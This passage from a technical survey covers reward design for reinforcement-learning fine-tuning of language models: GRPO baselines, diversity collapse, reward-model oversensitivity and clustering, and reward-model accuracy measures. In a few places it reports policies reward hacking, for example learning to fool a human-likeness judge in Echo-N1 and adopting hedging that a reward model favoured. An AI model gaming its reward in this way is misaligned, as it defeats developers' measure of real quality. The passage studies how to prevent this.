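The proposed fix, CoRPO, never lets the baseline fall below the minimum reward for a correct response. Garg and colleagues set this threshold to 0:

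baseline = max(0, group mean)

The wrong verdict in the example then gets an advantage of −1.

CoRPO keeps a failure's advantage negative, but the failure can still become more likely, because a constant baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. Suppose a policy has a separate logit for each of two failures, writes each half the time, and earns −1 for one and −2 for the other. With a baseline of 0, the milder failure's logit falls by 0.5 when that failure is sampled and rises by 1 when the worse one is. On average it rises by 0.25, exactly as it does when the baseline is the policy's mean reward of −1.5. This helps if a −1 answer is closer to being right than a −2 answer, but it can be harmful if the grades don't reflect that.

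The experiments found only small differences. After training on coding, the CoRPO model solved 90.1% of the 157 mathematics problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 88.8% for GRPO, a difference of two problems. On coding, GRPO had the higher average accuracy, at 67.1% against 65.5% for CoRPO.

*GDEPO* (2026) describes how a correct answer can lose probability when developers add other rewards to the reward for correctness, because its total score can fall below the group mean. For example, if three correct answers in the right format score 2 and a fourth in the wrong format scores 1, the mean is 1.75 and the fourth gets an advantage of −0.75.

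Garg and colleagues found that a coarser rating scale can work better than a finer one. After CoRPO training with a four-value scale, average accuracy was 56% on the training domain and 53% on the other domain, compared with 37% and 50% with ratings from 0 to 10. They suspect that small amounts of partial credit produced weak gradients. All the rewards came from known answers, so the result may not carry over to learned reward models, whose small score differences are less reliable.

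### Many equally good policies

Even with exact gradients, ties can also leave the best policy undetermined. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows this for pass/fail rewards. Without a KL penalty, a policy that always writes the same correct answer has the same objective value as one that spreads its probability over thousands of correct answers, because both have an expected reward of 1.

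The KL penalty singles out one optimal policy. This policy multiplies the starting probability of every correct answer by the same factor, exp(1/β), before normalising, so correct answers keep their relative probabilities. As β approaches zero, it approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the starting policy with all wrong answers removed. The β needed for a given success rate depends on the starting policy's success rate. To reach 90%, β must be 0.23 if the policy starts at 10% and 0.45 if it starts at 50%.

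A real language model may be unable to represent the filtered model, and training it with a small β can then make it collapse onto a few answers. Dymetman illustrates this with texts of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, that count as correct if the first and last tokens match. The policy's choice of each token depends only on the previous one, so it can't use the first token when choosing the last. It can still make them match by copying the previous token each time. The filtered model gives about 49% of its probability to correct texts that don't simply repeat one token. After training, the policy gave 97% to the texts 000, 111 and 222 with β = 0.2, and 97% to 000 alone with β = 0.1. Other policies with the same restriction are closer to the filtered model, but they produce correct texts less often, and a small β makes correctness outweigh everything else.

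Gradient training can collapse even when the policy can represent the filtered model, as it did in a version of the experiment where the policy sees all previous tokens. A simple case in which each answer has its own logit suggests why. The update to a correct answer's logit is proportional to the answer's current probability. If two correct answers start at 20% and 10%, the first answer's logit rises twice as fast, so the gap between their probabilities widens.

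Dymetman offers this as an explanation for a pattern seen in training with verifiable rewards. The accuracy of a single answer improves, but the chance that at least one of many attempts is right can fall below the starting model's. He presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction, and the toy experiment tests only a rule-based reward.

A language model can still lose diversity when the reward model's scores are continuous. Without a KL penalty, if one response has the highest score, the optimal policy writes only that response. When many responses are equally good, score differences unrelated to quality determine which one the policy favors.

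## Oversensitivity: when continuous scores rank equals

A reward model that outputs real numbers almost never gives two different texts the same score, so it ranks responses even when none is better than another. Suppose someone asks who won the men's singles at Wimbledon in 2023 and only wants the name. The policy writes four answers, three that correctly name Carlos Alcaraz and one that names Novak Djokovic, who lost the final. The scores below are invented.

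| Answer | Score | Advantage over the group mean | After GRPO's division | After GRPO's division, if correct answers tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos Alcaraz, who beat Novak Djokovic. | 21 | +8 | +0.97 | +0.58 |
| It was Carlos Alcaraz. | 19 | +6 | +0.73 | +0.58 |
| Alcaraz. | 12 | −1 | −0.12 | +0.58 |
| Novak Djokovic. | 0 | −13 | −1.58 | −1.73 |

The reward model scores every correct answer higher than the wrong one, but the third correct answer still has a negative advantage. Much of the update separates answers that are equally useful to the user.

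### Splitting ranking accuracy in two

In 2026, a group of researchers proposed two measures to replace ranking accuracy. Discriminative ability is the chance that the better of two responses gets the higher score. Specificity is the chance that two equally good responses get the same score. To allow for near-ties, both measures use a tolerance ε:

discriminative ability = P(r(x, y) − r(x, y′) > ε, given that y is better)

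specificity = P(|r(x, y) − r(x, y′)| < ε, given that y and y′ are equally good)

Oversensitivity is 1 minus specificity. If only exact ties count as equal, ranking accuracy is a weighted average of the two measures:

accuracy = P(different quality) · discriminative ability + P(equal quality) · specificity

The Wimbledon answers form six pairs. Three pair a correct answer with the wrong one, and the reward model scores the correct answer higher each time. The other three pair two correct answers, and the model never scores them equally. Discriminative ability is therefore 100%, specificity is 0% and accuracy is 50%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the scores of 21 and 19 count as equal, which raises specificity to 33%. A benchmark in which every pair has a better and a worse response measures only discriminative ability, so a reward model can get a perfect score on it and still be highly oversensitive.

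### Perfect order with noisy equals

In the researchers' theory, responses fall into quality classes, and a response's score is the level of its class plus noise. If there are two classes, right and wrong, with levels s apart, and the noise is uniform between −s/2 and s/2, then the lowest possible score for a right answer equals the highest possible score for a wrong one. The reward model always orders right and wrong answers correctly, but its scores for two right answers can differ by almost s.

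If we measure scores in units of s, the difference between two noise terms lies between −1 and 1, and small differences are the most common. For a tolerance between 0 and 1, this gives

specificity = 2ε − ε² and discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

With no tolerance, discriminative ability is 100% and specificity is 0%. A larger tolerance hides more of the noise but also more of the real differences. For raw scores, the average of the two measures peaks at 5/6, or 83%, when ε = 2/3, where specificity is 8/9 and discriminative ability is 7/9. A threshold halfway between the two levels reaches 100% on both measures, because the noise never crosses it.

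The threshold has to be in roughly the right place. If it is off by a fraction t of the distance between the levels, some answers in one class land on the wrong side. With equal numbers of pairs from each class, the average of the two measures falls to 1 − t + t²/2, which is below 5/6 when t exceeds about 18%.

These measures classify each score difference as acceptable or not, but the policy gradient weights every difference by its size. The share of reward variance that is noise is therefore more informative about the gradient. In this model, noise contributes s²/12 to the variance and the real difference between right and wrong answers contributes p(1 − p)s², where p is the share of right answers. Noise makes up 25% of the variance when half the answers are right, 48% when 90% are right and 89% when 99% are right.

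Oversensitivity does the most damage on prompts the policy almost always answers correctly. For these prompts, most groups of sampled answers contain only correct ones. Thresholding gives these answers equal scores, which produce no policy gradient. Raw scores still differ because of noise, and GRPO amplifies those differences when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

### When the classes overlap

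Bounded noise is a generous assumption, so the researchers also analyse Gaussian noise, which sometimes gives a wrong answer a higher score than a right one. They prove that a threshold midway between the classes still gives a higher average of specificity and discriminative ability than raw scores do, for any tolerance smaller than the gap between the classes.

That result depends on weighting the two measures equally, and on counting a tie between a right and a wrong answer as a complete failure. A tie loses some signal, but a reversal pushes the policy the wrong way. The table shows how a midway threshold affects pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The last two columns give the correlation between score and correctness when half the answers are right.

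| Gap between classes, in standard deviations of the noise | Raw scores: right order | Two levels: right order | Two levels: tied | Two levels: reversed | Correlation, raw | Correlation, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 47.8% | 42.7% | 9.5% | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 92.1% | 70.8% | 26.7% | 2.5% | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 98.3% | 87.1% | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 95.5% | 4.4% | 0.05% | 0.89 | 0.95 |

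With a gap of 2, raw scores reverse 7.9% of these pairs, while the threshold reverses only 2.5%. But the threshold discards information, because a score far above it is better evidence of a right answer than one just above it.

The correlation reflects both effects. As the section on reward variance showed, it determines how much of the spread in proxy scores turns into ground-truth reward at the start of training. Raw scores have a higher correlation than rounded scores until the gap reaches about 2.4 standard deviations, where raw scores order about 95% of right–wrong pairs correctly. If the errors are random, rounding improves the gradient only for a reward model that is already very good at distinguishing right responses from wrong ones. The reward models that Razin and colleagues trained were far less accurate than that on pairs of Pythia's responses, although many of those pairs were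 probably close in quality.

### Does quality come in classes?

The argument for discretisation assumes that some responses are truly equal. This is reasonable for a question with one right answer, but one essay can be slightly clearer than another. A long series of barely distinguishable improvements can add up to an obvious difference, so any division of that range into levels has to separate some nearly equal responses.

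Whether two responses are equal also depends on what the user wants. The answer "Alcaraz" is as good as a full sentence for someone filling in a crossword, but perhaps not for someone who has never followed tennis. Preference data alone can't show whether two responses are equal, because labellers might split evenly when nobody sees a difference or when half strongly prefer one response and half the other.

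The formal results cover two classes with equal noise. The researchers expect the results to extend to several classes but have not proved it, and they doubt that real noise is equal across classes.

### Reward clustering

Reward clustering gives the same reward to responses whose scores are too close to distinguish. It uses an existing reward model and needs no new training, unlike ordinal reward models, which learn a few levels from graded preferences.

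For each response, the algorithm runs the reward model four times with dropout, which randomly switches off 2% of the network's activations on each pass. The standard deviation σ of the resulting scores serves as an estimate of the model's uncertainty. For every pair of responses, the algorithm then computes the probability that their scores differ by less than a set amount Δ:

P(equal) = Φ((Δ − m)/v) − Φ((−Δ − m)/v), with v = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

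Here m is the difference between the two scores and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The algorithm merges responses into clusters as long as every pair in a cluster has a probability of equality above a second setting, p\*. It then replaces the scores with whole numbers that rank the clusters by their average score.

For the Skywork reward models, the researchers set Δ to 10 and p\* to 0.8. With these settings, and assuming σ is 0.5 for each Wimbledon answer, the scores of 21 and 12 have a 92% probability of equality, so all three correct answers form one cluster. The scores of 12 and 0 have only a 0.2% probability of equality, so the wrong answer stays separate. The rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0, which produce the advantages in the last column of the first table.

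If the third answer had scored 11.5, its probability of being equal to the top answer would have been only 76%, so it would have formed its own cluster. The rewards would have been 2, 2, 1 and 0, and the third answer would again have had a negative advantage. Clustering removes many small differences but enlarges those near a cluster boundary. It also can't fix a reward model whose scores vary more among right answers than between right and wrong ones.

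The estimate of uncertainty may matter less than the choice of Δ. Developers usually train reward models without dropout, so the scatter dropout causes only roughly measures the model's uncertainty. In a test with Skywork V1, using 3, 4, 8 or 12 passes made almost no difference. That test is weak evidence because clustering averaged 70.7% to 70.9% across the two measures, about the same as raw scores in the main results (70.8%).

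Clustering also takes time. It cut GRPO's training speed from 64 to 56 prompts per minute.

### The trade-off on a benchmark

The researchers tested clustering on the "Ties" part of RewardBench 2, where a prompt can have several acceptable answers. They assumed that all acceptable answers to a prompt are equally good and all unacceptable ones equally bad, and set the tolerance to 10% of the spread of scores for that prompt. They had chosen Δ and p\* using 13 handwritten prompts. The last column shows the share of prompts for which every acceptable answer scored above every unacceptable one.

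| Reward model | Specificity, raw → clustered | Discriminative ability, raw → clustered | All acceptable answers on top, raw → clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.2% → 97.4% | 99.0% → 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 45.2% → 50.4% | 98.1% → 96.0% | 88.2% → 67.7% |
| GRM | 41.4% → 78.5% | 97.0% → 82.6% | 83.3% → 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 35.4% → 56.0% | 93.3% → 85.4% | 68.6% → 36.3% |

All four reward models were excellent at ordering better and worse answers but poor at recognising answers of equal quality. Clustering raised the average of the two measures for every model, from 69.2% to 80.6% for GRM but only from 71.7% to 73.2% for Skywork V2. But with clustering applied to GRM, at least one acceptable answer no longer scored above all the unacceptable ones on almost two thirds of prompts.

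Simpler methods helped less. Splitting the scores at the median raised specificity to about 60% but cut discriminative ability to about 67%, because acceptable answers rarely make up half of the total. Averaging the four dropout scores without clustering them did not improve on raw scores, so the benefit of clustering comes from the ties it creates.

### A planted preference for hedging

Random noise slows learning, but a consistent preference between responses of equal quality teaches the policy something unintended. To study this, the researchers trained reward models mostly on pairs in which one response followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the remaining 10% or 20% of pairs, both responses were equally correct or equally wrong, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe".

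Policies trained on the raw scores first became better at following instructions, then got worse as they hedged more. With 20% hedging pairs, one such policy answered a riddle with "You could be a Casino possibly" and kept adding qualifications. The policy trained on clustered scores settled on a plain answer halfway through training. Across three runs, clustering allowed a little more hedging but preserved instruction-following. Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%.

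Clustering works here because the bonus for hedging is small compared with the penalty for a wrong answer. Two correct answers that differ only in their hedging usually land in the same cluster, so the policy gains nothing by adding "possibly". The bonus still affects the reward when it moves an answer's score across a cluster boundary. Few answers lie near a boundary when the reward model clearly separates correct answers from wrong ones, but many do when the two groups' scores overlap, and hedging can then raise the reward again.

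The experiment favours clustering because the researchers built in the structure their theory assumes. Real reward models may raise scores as much for a harmful style as for correct answers, and clustering would then leave the boost for that style in place.

### Training on real reward models

In a more realistic test, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on scores from each of the four reward models, using groups of eight responses. Half of the 60,000 prompts came from mathematics and instruction-following datasets, without their answers, and half from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. They used two KL weights, with three runs per setting, and tested the policies on MATH, GSM8K and IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that can be checked precisely.

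This gives 24 comparisons between raw and clustered scores. Clustering was better in ten, with no clear difference in the other 14. The team counted a difference only if the ranges within one standard deviation of each average did not overlap. Chance alone would produce about one such gain in 24 independent comparisons, so the overall benefit looks real. However, the comparisons aren't fully independent, because each pair of training setups appears three times, once per benchmark.

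The results on MATH are less reassuring than the count suggests. Before this training, the model solved 47.2% of the problems.

| Reward model | β = 0.01, raw | β = 0.01, clustered | β = 0.05, raw | β = 0.05, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% | 38.0% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

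With Skywork V2 and the stronger KL penalty, the average was 18 points lower with clustering. In one of the three runs, the policy collapsed and answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the actual question. The average and its standard deviation of 28 points are consistent with two runs near 50% and one near 1%. The collapse made the standard deviation so large that the drop didn't count as a clear difference. Policies trained on raw scores sometimes failed in the same way, so clustering may not have caused the collapse, but it didn't prevent it.

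Clustering helped most where the raw scores did the most harm. ArmoRM's raw scores cut accuracy by more than half, and clustering recovered most of the loss. With GRM, raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.05 helped more than clustering did, so it makes sense for a developer to try that simpler change first.

All 24 comparisons used one base model and one algorithm, GRPO, whose division makes oversensitivity unusually harmful. RLOO keeps small score differences small, so it might benefit less from clustering. All three benchmarks also have right and wrong answers. Half of the training prompts were open-ended conversations, where quality is least likely to fall into classes, but the team didn't test whether clustering made the policy better or worse at them.

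### Empathy and reference answers

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested discrete rewards on open-ended conversation. They trained Qwen3-32B to be an empathetic companion, a task in which the best reply depends on the person. Their empathy reward is 1 if a judge considers the reply better than a reference answer and 0 otherwise. The reference answers came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored 3 out of 5 for quality.

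The team also tried WorldPM, a reward model that outputs a continuous score. Training on its scores worked less well than training on discrete rewards, and reward hacking began sooner. WorldPM had correctly ordered 98.0% of the pairs in the team's test set and 78.3% of pairs with replies from an unfamiliar model, so good ordering did not make its raw scores safe to optimise.

A reward based on a reference answer is both discrete and bounded, and the bound also removes the incentive for extreme scores. The comparison can't separate the effect of the bound from the benefit of treating near-equal replies alike. A sigmoid centred on the same reference would be a useful third option to test, since it limits the reward without creating ties.

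Discrete rewards can still lead to reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues also gave a reward of 1 for replies that a judge classified as human. A version of the judge that saw only the reply was right 90.8% of the time, but the policy learned to sound natural while ignoring the logic of the conversation. Every reply that the judge misclassified as human earned the full reward. Rounding removes score differences within a class but doesn't correct the reward model's classification errors.

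### Tiers for exact scores

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SSL*, found a benefit from coarser rewards even when a program could measure success exactly. They trained vision-language models to operate computer interfaces and language models to solve mazes, Sudoku and grid puzzles. When the task is to click a button, the reward is 1 if the click lands inside it, plus a bonus of up to 0.2 for landing near the centre. The bonus has four tiers, so slightly better aim usually doesn't change the reward.

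With models of 3 billion parameters, tiered rewards also led to the best results:

| Average score | Pass/fail reward | Continuous reward | Tiered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short computer tasks | 75.6% | 79.2% | 82.4% |
| Mazes, Sudoku and grid puzzles | 28.6% | 32.1% | 39.3% |

At 7 billion parameters, the lead of tiered over continuous rewards shrank to less than 2 points on both sets of tasks. On the computer tasks, four tiers averaged 70.5% overall, compared with 66.9% for two tiers and 69.6% for eight.

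Wu and colleagues attribute the advantage of tiered rewards to lower estimator variance. Continuous rewards produced 2.1 times as much variance as tiered ones on the computer tasks and 3.5 times as much on the puzzles. The researchers argue that clicks 45 and 50 pixels from the target are practically equal, yet a continuous reward can make one more likely and the other less likely.

The variance figures alone don't show that the tiered gradient is better. Multiplying every reward by 1.5 raises the variance by a factor of 2.25 but also makes the expected gradient 1.5 times larger, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. A fair comparison needs that ratio, and the team measured only the noise. The rewards also differed in more than their granularity. On the puzzles, the continuous reward counted matching cells, while the tiered one combined a pass/fail check with a score for larger blocks.

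Their theorem, which compares tiered rewards with pass/fail ones, doesn't fill the gap. According to the theorem, the bonus never lowers the signal-to-noise ratio if its covariance with the direction of the pass/fail gradient is zero or positive. Adding a random number to each reward is a counterexample. The random number has zero covariance with that direction, so it meets the condition, but it adds only noise and so lowers the ratio.

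The higher scores are still evidence for tiers, at least for small models. But they come from exact measurements, and Wu and colleagues suggest that continuous scores may be better when they come from a well-calibrated learned reward model.

### Which kind of score gives the better gradient?

Other experiments give conflicting results on whether discrete or continuous rewards work better. *SAIL-RL* (2025), which teaches multimodal models when and how to reason, reports that rewards of 0 or 1 beat continuous ones between 0 and 1 by 3.2 points on average. *SWE-RL* (2025) found the opposite when training a Llama 3 model to repair software. Its continuous reward measures how closely the model's patch resembles the real one, while the discrete version gives 1 only for an exact match. Exact matches were so rare that the average discrete reward was still close to zero at the end of training, and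 the continuous reward produced better repairs.

The learning algorithm can also cause continuous and discrete rewards to give different results. In *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (2015), models trained with Q-learning, which learns to predict future rewards, seemed to have more trouble with continuous rewards than with discrete ones. The paper suggests this may be because the continuous reward was the model's own probability for the correct answer, which changed as the model learned.

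No kind of score is better in general. The better choice depends on whether the small differences between scores are real, and on whether the policy's responses fall on both sides of the boundaries:

| Situation | Better gradient |
|---|---|
| Answers are right or wrong, and the reward model separates the two clearly | Discrete |
| The reward model has a weak but consistent preference among equal responses | Discrete, if few responses lie near a boundary |
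| The policy has almost mastered the prompt, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation | Discrete |
| Nearly every response fails, and the score measures real progress | Continuous, or several tiers |
| Quality varies smoothly, and small score differences are reliable | Continuous |
| Right and wrong answers overlap heavily in score, and the errors are random | Continuous, without dividing by the standard deviation |

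Learned reward models often fall into the first three rows on factual questions and mathematics, so clustering is sensible there. For creative writing or advice, there is too little evidence to prefer it. Extra reward variance in the raw scores is an advantage only if it reflects quality.

To check which row applies before training, developers can sample several responses per prompt from the policy and ask people which pairs are equally good. They can then compare the score gaps in those pairs with the gaps in pairs where one response is clearly better. If the two barely overlap, a tolerance set between them removes mostly noise. If they overlap heavily, no tolerance can separate the noise from the signal, and the reward model needs improvement.

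## Reward errors: harmful, harmless and helpful

Developers usually choose a reward model by its ranking accuracy, but accuracy is a poor guide to how good the trained policy will be. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this early on in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. They trained reward models to judge the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers, stopping training at different points to get accuracies between 44% and 77%. They then used PPO with these reward models to train three sizes of T5, an older Google language model. On all three tasks, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model rather than the most accurate one.

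This evidence is fairly weak. The team judged the policies with three other reward models, which were 70%, 78% and 71% accurate, no better than the best reward models under test. Picking the best of many policies also favours lucky runs. Chen and colleagues suggest that moderately accurate reward models help because their scores vary more, but on factuality the best one's scores varied less.

Later work on larger models suggests the same. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, where for most prompts the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. They tested how well scores on this benchmark predict a reward model's performance in two uses.

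The benchmark predicts performance in best-of-N sampling very well. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, wrote 16 responses per prompt, and each of 113 reward models chose one. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average performance of their chosen responses on seven tests.

The benchmark only identified the reward models that were worst for training. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all raised Tulu's average over nine tests from 54.1 to about 60, as long as they suited the policy. The similarity in results may be partly because the team reported the best checkpoint over many settings, which hides how soon each policy began to deteriorate.

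Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. These were built from Llama 3.1 Instruct rather than Tulu, although both descend from the same base model. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and advise developers to copy a top reward model's recipe rather than use the model itself. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims a much higher correlation with both best-of-N and PPO results than other benchmarks, but for the narrower task of matching individual users' preferences.

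Ranking accuracy doesn't measure the spread of the scores, so Razin and colleagues could construct a perfectly accurate reward model that makes a language model train arbitrarily slowly. Accuracy can also miss oversensitivity. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines another weakness of accuracy, that it counts every wrongly ordered pair as equally harmful.

### Probability times advantage

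Whether an error matters depends on how it changes the update. Shang and colleagues analyse a single prompt with a fixed set of possible responses, exact gradients, infinitely small steps and no KL penalty. In the simplest case, each response has its own logit. Raising the logit of response y makes y more likely at the rate π(y)(1 − π(y)) and makes every other response z less likely at the rate π(y)π(z). The effect on the average score V is therefore π(y)(r(y) − V), and gradient ascent moves each logit at exactly this rate:

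growth of y's logit = π(y) · (r(y) − V) = probability × advantage

This formula implies that two kinds of error do little harm. The first is an error in the score of a response that falls below the policy's average, V. Following the exact gradient can only raise V, so a response that starts below the average always has a negative advantage, and its logit keeps falling. If the reward model gives a poor answer −0.9 when the correct score is −0.7, the policy still learns to avoid it. However, an error that puts the best response below the average is harmful, because training then suppresses the response the policy should learn.

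The other kind concerns responses that the policy almost never writes. These responses are rarely sampled, and even with exact gradients, errors in their scores would matter little, because each error is multiplied by the response's low probability.

### The pull of mediocre responses

The gradient multiplies each response's advantage by its probability, so the logit of a likely but mediocre response can grow much faster than that of a rare, excellent one. Suppose a policy has three possible responses. The table shows how fast their logits grow when the scores are correct and when the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1.

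| Response | Probability | True reward | Advantage | Logit growth | Advantage with the error | Logit growth with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | 1 | +1.62 | +0.016 | +1.98 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 20% | 0.8 | +1.42 | +0.284 | −0.02 | −0.004 |
| Bad | 79% | −1 | −0.38 | −0.300 | −0.02 | −0.016 |

The mediocre response's logit grows more than 17 times as fast as the best response's when the scores are correct, but with the error, only the best response's logit grows.

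The difference compounds over training. If we repeat the calculation with a step size of 0.1, the policy trained on correct scores writes the mediocre response about 95% of the time after 100 steps. The average score is then close to 0.8, so the mediocre response has almost no advantage left, and the best response is too rare to grow quickly. The best response's probability drops below 0.1% before recovering and takes roughly 100,000 steps to reach 50%. With the error, it takes about 330 steps.

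Reward variance at the start of training does not predict this. It is 0.54 with the correct scores and 0.04 with the error, yet the policy trains about 300 times faster with the error. Shang and colleagues explain that the variance under the correct scores collapses later, when the policy settles on the mediocre response. This result is consistent with the theorem on reward variance, which only sets a minimum training time.

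A KL penalty would change which policy training converges to, as well as how quickly. With β = 0.1 and correct scores, the optimal policy in this example still writes the mediocre response 73% of the time, because that response started out 20 times as likely as the best one. With the error, the optimal policy almost always writes the best response.

Shang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume one best response, one mediocre response with a positive reward, and a set of bad responses that share a reward of zero or less. Each response has its own logit, as before. If p is the starting probability of the best response, the time needed to get close to the highest reward is

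with correct scores: at least C₁ · p^(−14/13)

with the mediocre response scored as low as the bad ones: at most C₂ · p^(−1)

C₁ and C₂ depend on the rewards and on how close to the maximum the policy has to get. As p approaches zero, the gap between the two times grows without limit.

The theorem applies only when the bad responses have a combined starting probability between 5% and 10% of the mediocre reward, which means 4% to 8% for the rewards in the table. The best response must also start with a probability below about one in a million. The mediocre response therefore starts with more than 90% of the probability, so the theorem does not cover the three-response example. Making the best response a million times rarer multiplies the guaranteed ratio between the two times by only 2.9, although the example suggests that the real ratio can be far larger.

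The team also simulated less extreme starting points. The policy chose among five responses, with a mediocre one starting at 50% probability and the best one at 5%, 10% or 15%. It still moved to the mediocre response first, and stayed there longer when the best one started with a lower probability. Training on sampled responses instead of exact gradients led to the same pattern.

The same mechanism makes some errors harmful even if they don't cause reward hacking. Suppose the mediocre response in the table is really worth −1 and the reward model wrongly gives it 0.8. The best response still has the highest score, so the policy would eventually reach it, but it would first stay on a bad answer for tens of thousands of steps. This does much more harm than a stall on a truly mediocre response, which is only 0.2 points worse than the best one.

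### When responses resemble each other

Responses in a real language model don't have separate logits. Shang and colleagues represent this by giving each response a list of features. The similarity s(y, z) between two responses is the inner product of their features, and the growth formula becomes

growth of y's logit = Σ π(z) · (r(z) − V) · s(y, z)

where the sum runs over all responses, including y itself. Suppose the best and mediocre responses in the table have a similarity of 0.5, each response has a similarity of 1 with itself, and all other similarities are 0. With correct scores, the best response's logit now grows at 0.016 + 0.5 × 0.284, or about 0.158, because the push on the mediocre response carries it along. With the mediocre response scored at −1, it grows at only 0.018. The error that used to help now slows the best response down at the start.

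If the similarity is −0.5 instead, correct scores lower the best response's logit at a rate of 0.126. Shang and colleagues prove that under some starting conditions with negative similarity, the policy never exceeds the mediocre reward, even though there are parameters that favour the best response. They also prove that when the similarity is positive and high enough, scoring the mediocre response low can keep the policy from ever reaching the best one.

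Mediocre answers often have a lot in common with excellent ones. An explanation may be correct but end clumsily, and a very low score would discourage the correct reasoning along with the clumsy ending. Deliberately underrating mediocre answers is therefore risky unless a developer knows how the policy generalises from one answer to another.

| Error | Usual effect | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
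| A response gets the wrong score, but one below the policy's average | Harmless | It is the best response |
| A very unlikely response gets the wrong score | Harmless | Training makes it likely |
| A likely, mediocre response scores too low | Helpful | It closely resembles the best response |
| A likely, bad response gets a middling score | Harmful, because the policy stalls on it | It closely resembles the best response |
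| A bad response scores above the best one | Harmful, because it can cause reward hacking | The policy never gets near it |

### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used these categories to modify ranking accuracy. The standard measure counts an example as correct if the preferred response scores higher than every rejected one. Their harm-aware accuracy also counts it as correct if every rejected response scores below the average of the policy's own responses to that prompt:

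highest rejected score < max(preferred score, policy's average score)

Suppose the policy's average score is 0.5 and the preferred response scores 0.2. A rejected response scoring 0.3 would be an error under standard accuracy but not under the harm-aware version, because training would still push the policy away from it. A rejected response scoring 0.7 would be an error under both. Computing the average requires sampling from the policy, which takes little compute compared with a training run.

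To compare the measures, the team used RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts to train four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, using 13 reward models and three runs per combination. ArmoRM again served as the ground truth. They then checked how well each measure, computed before training, predicted which reward models would produce the largest ground-truth gains.

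Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than standard accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also tended to produce a gain closer to that of the best available reward model than choosing by standard accuracy did. The pattern held with different prompts, with another reward model as ground truth, and with a GPT model judging the policies.

Even so, all the correlations were below 0.4, and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.4, positive or negative, about one time in six, so the measure is too weak to base a choice on. The team also tried giving less weight to examples with unlikely responses, but this didn't help consistently.

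The measures predicted the gains much worse when the team computed them on RewardBench 2 instead of on the training prompts, and the correlations were negative. This fits Malik and colleagues' finding that a reward model's usefulness for training depends on how well it matches the policy and the prompts.

A reward model can also get 100% harm-aware accuracy by overrating the policy's own responses. If their average score exceeds the scores of all rejected responses, the order of the other responses doesn't affect the result. The measure also doesn't penalize a reward model for scoring the preferred response below the average, although training will then make a good answer less likely. Harm-aware accuracy works better as a supplement to standard accuracy than as a replacement.

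### Partial credit

Mediocre responses can also hold back training when a program checks the responses. If a task has two requirements, a developer can give 0.5 points for each one met or give 1 point only when the response meets both. With partial credit, the model could get stuck on any response that meets only one requirement.

Suppose a policy meets both requirements 1% of the time, only the easy one 29% of the time, and neither 70% of the time. If meeting only the easy requirement earns half credit, the average reward is 0.155. If each type of response had its own logit, the logit for half-correct responses would grow at a rate of 0.29 × 0.345, or 0.100, and the logit for fully correct responses at 0.01 × 0.845, or 0.008. With all-or-nothing rewards, only the logit for fully correct responses would grow, at 0.0099.

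Shang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-1.7B and GRPO. They built several datasets, each with its own pair of instructions added to every prompt. One instruction, for example, was to start the response with a verb. When the model followed one instruction much more often than the other before training, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing rewards could teach it both. When it initially followed both about equally often, both reward schemes tended to work. Results were similar with a Llama and an OLMo model.

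However, partial credit was sometimes the better choice. In some pairs where one instruction was much easier than the other, models given partial credit quickly learned both. All-or-nothing rewards sometimes failed on such pairs, especially when the model almost never followed both instructions at the start. Shang and colleagues also cite work on tasks the model could almost never solve at first, where starting with partial credit and later switching to all-or-nothing rewards worked better than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout.

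All-or-nothing rewards work only if the policy sometimes succeeds, because when no response in a group is fully correct, they all get the same reward and there is no gradient. Partial credit provides a gradient in many of those groups.

It also matters whether the policy can learn the two requirements separately. Suppose it meets the easy one with probability e and the hard one with probability h, independently and with a separate logit for each. Ignoring GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the pull on the hard requirement's logit is

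partial credit: 0.5 · h(1 − h)

all-or-nothing: e · h(1 − h)

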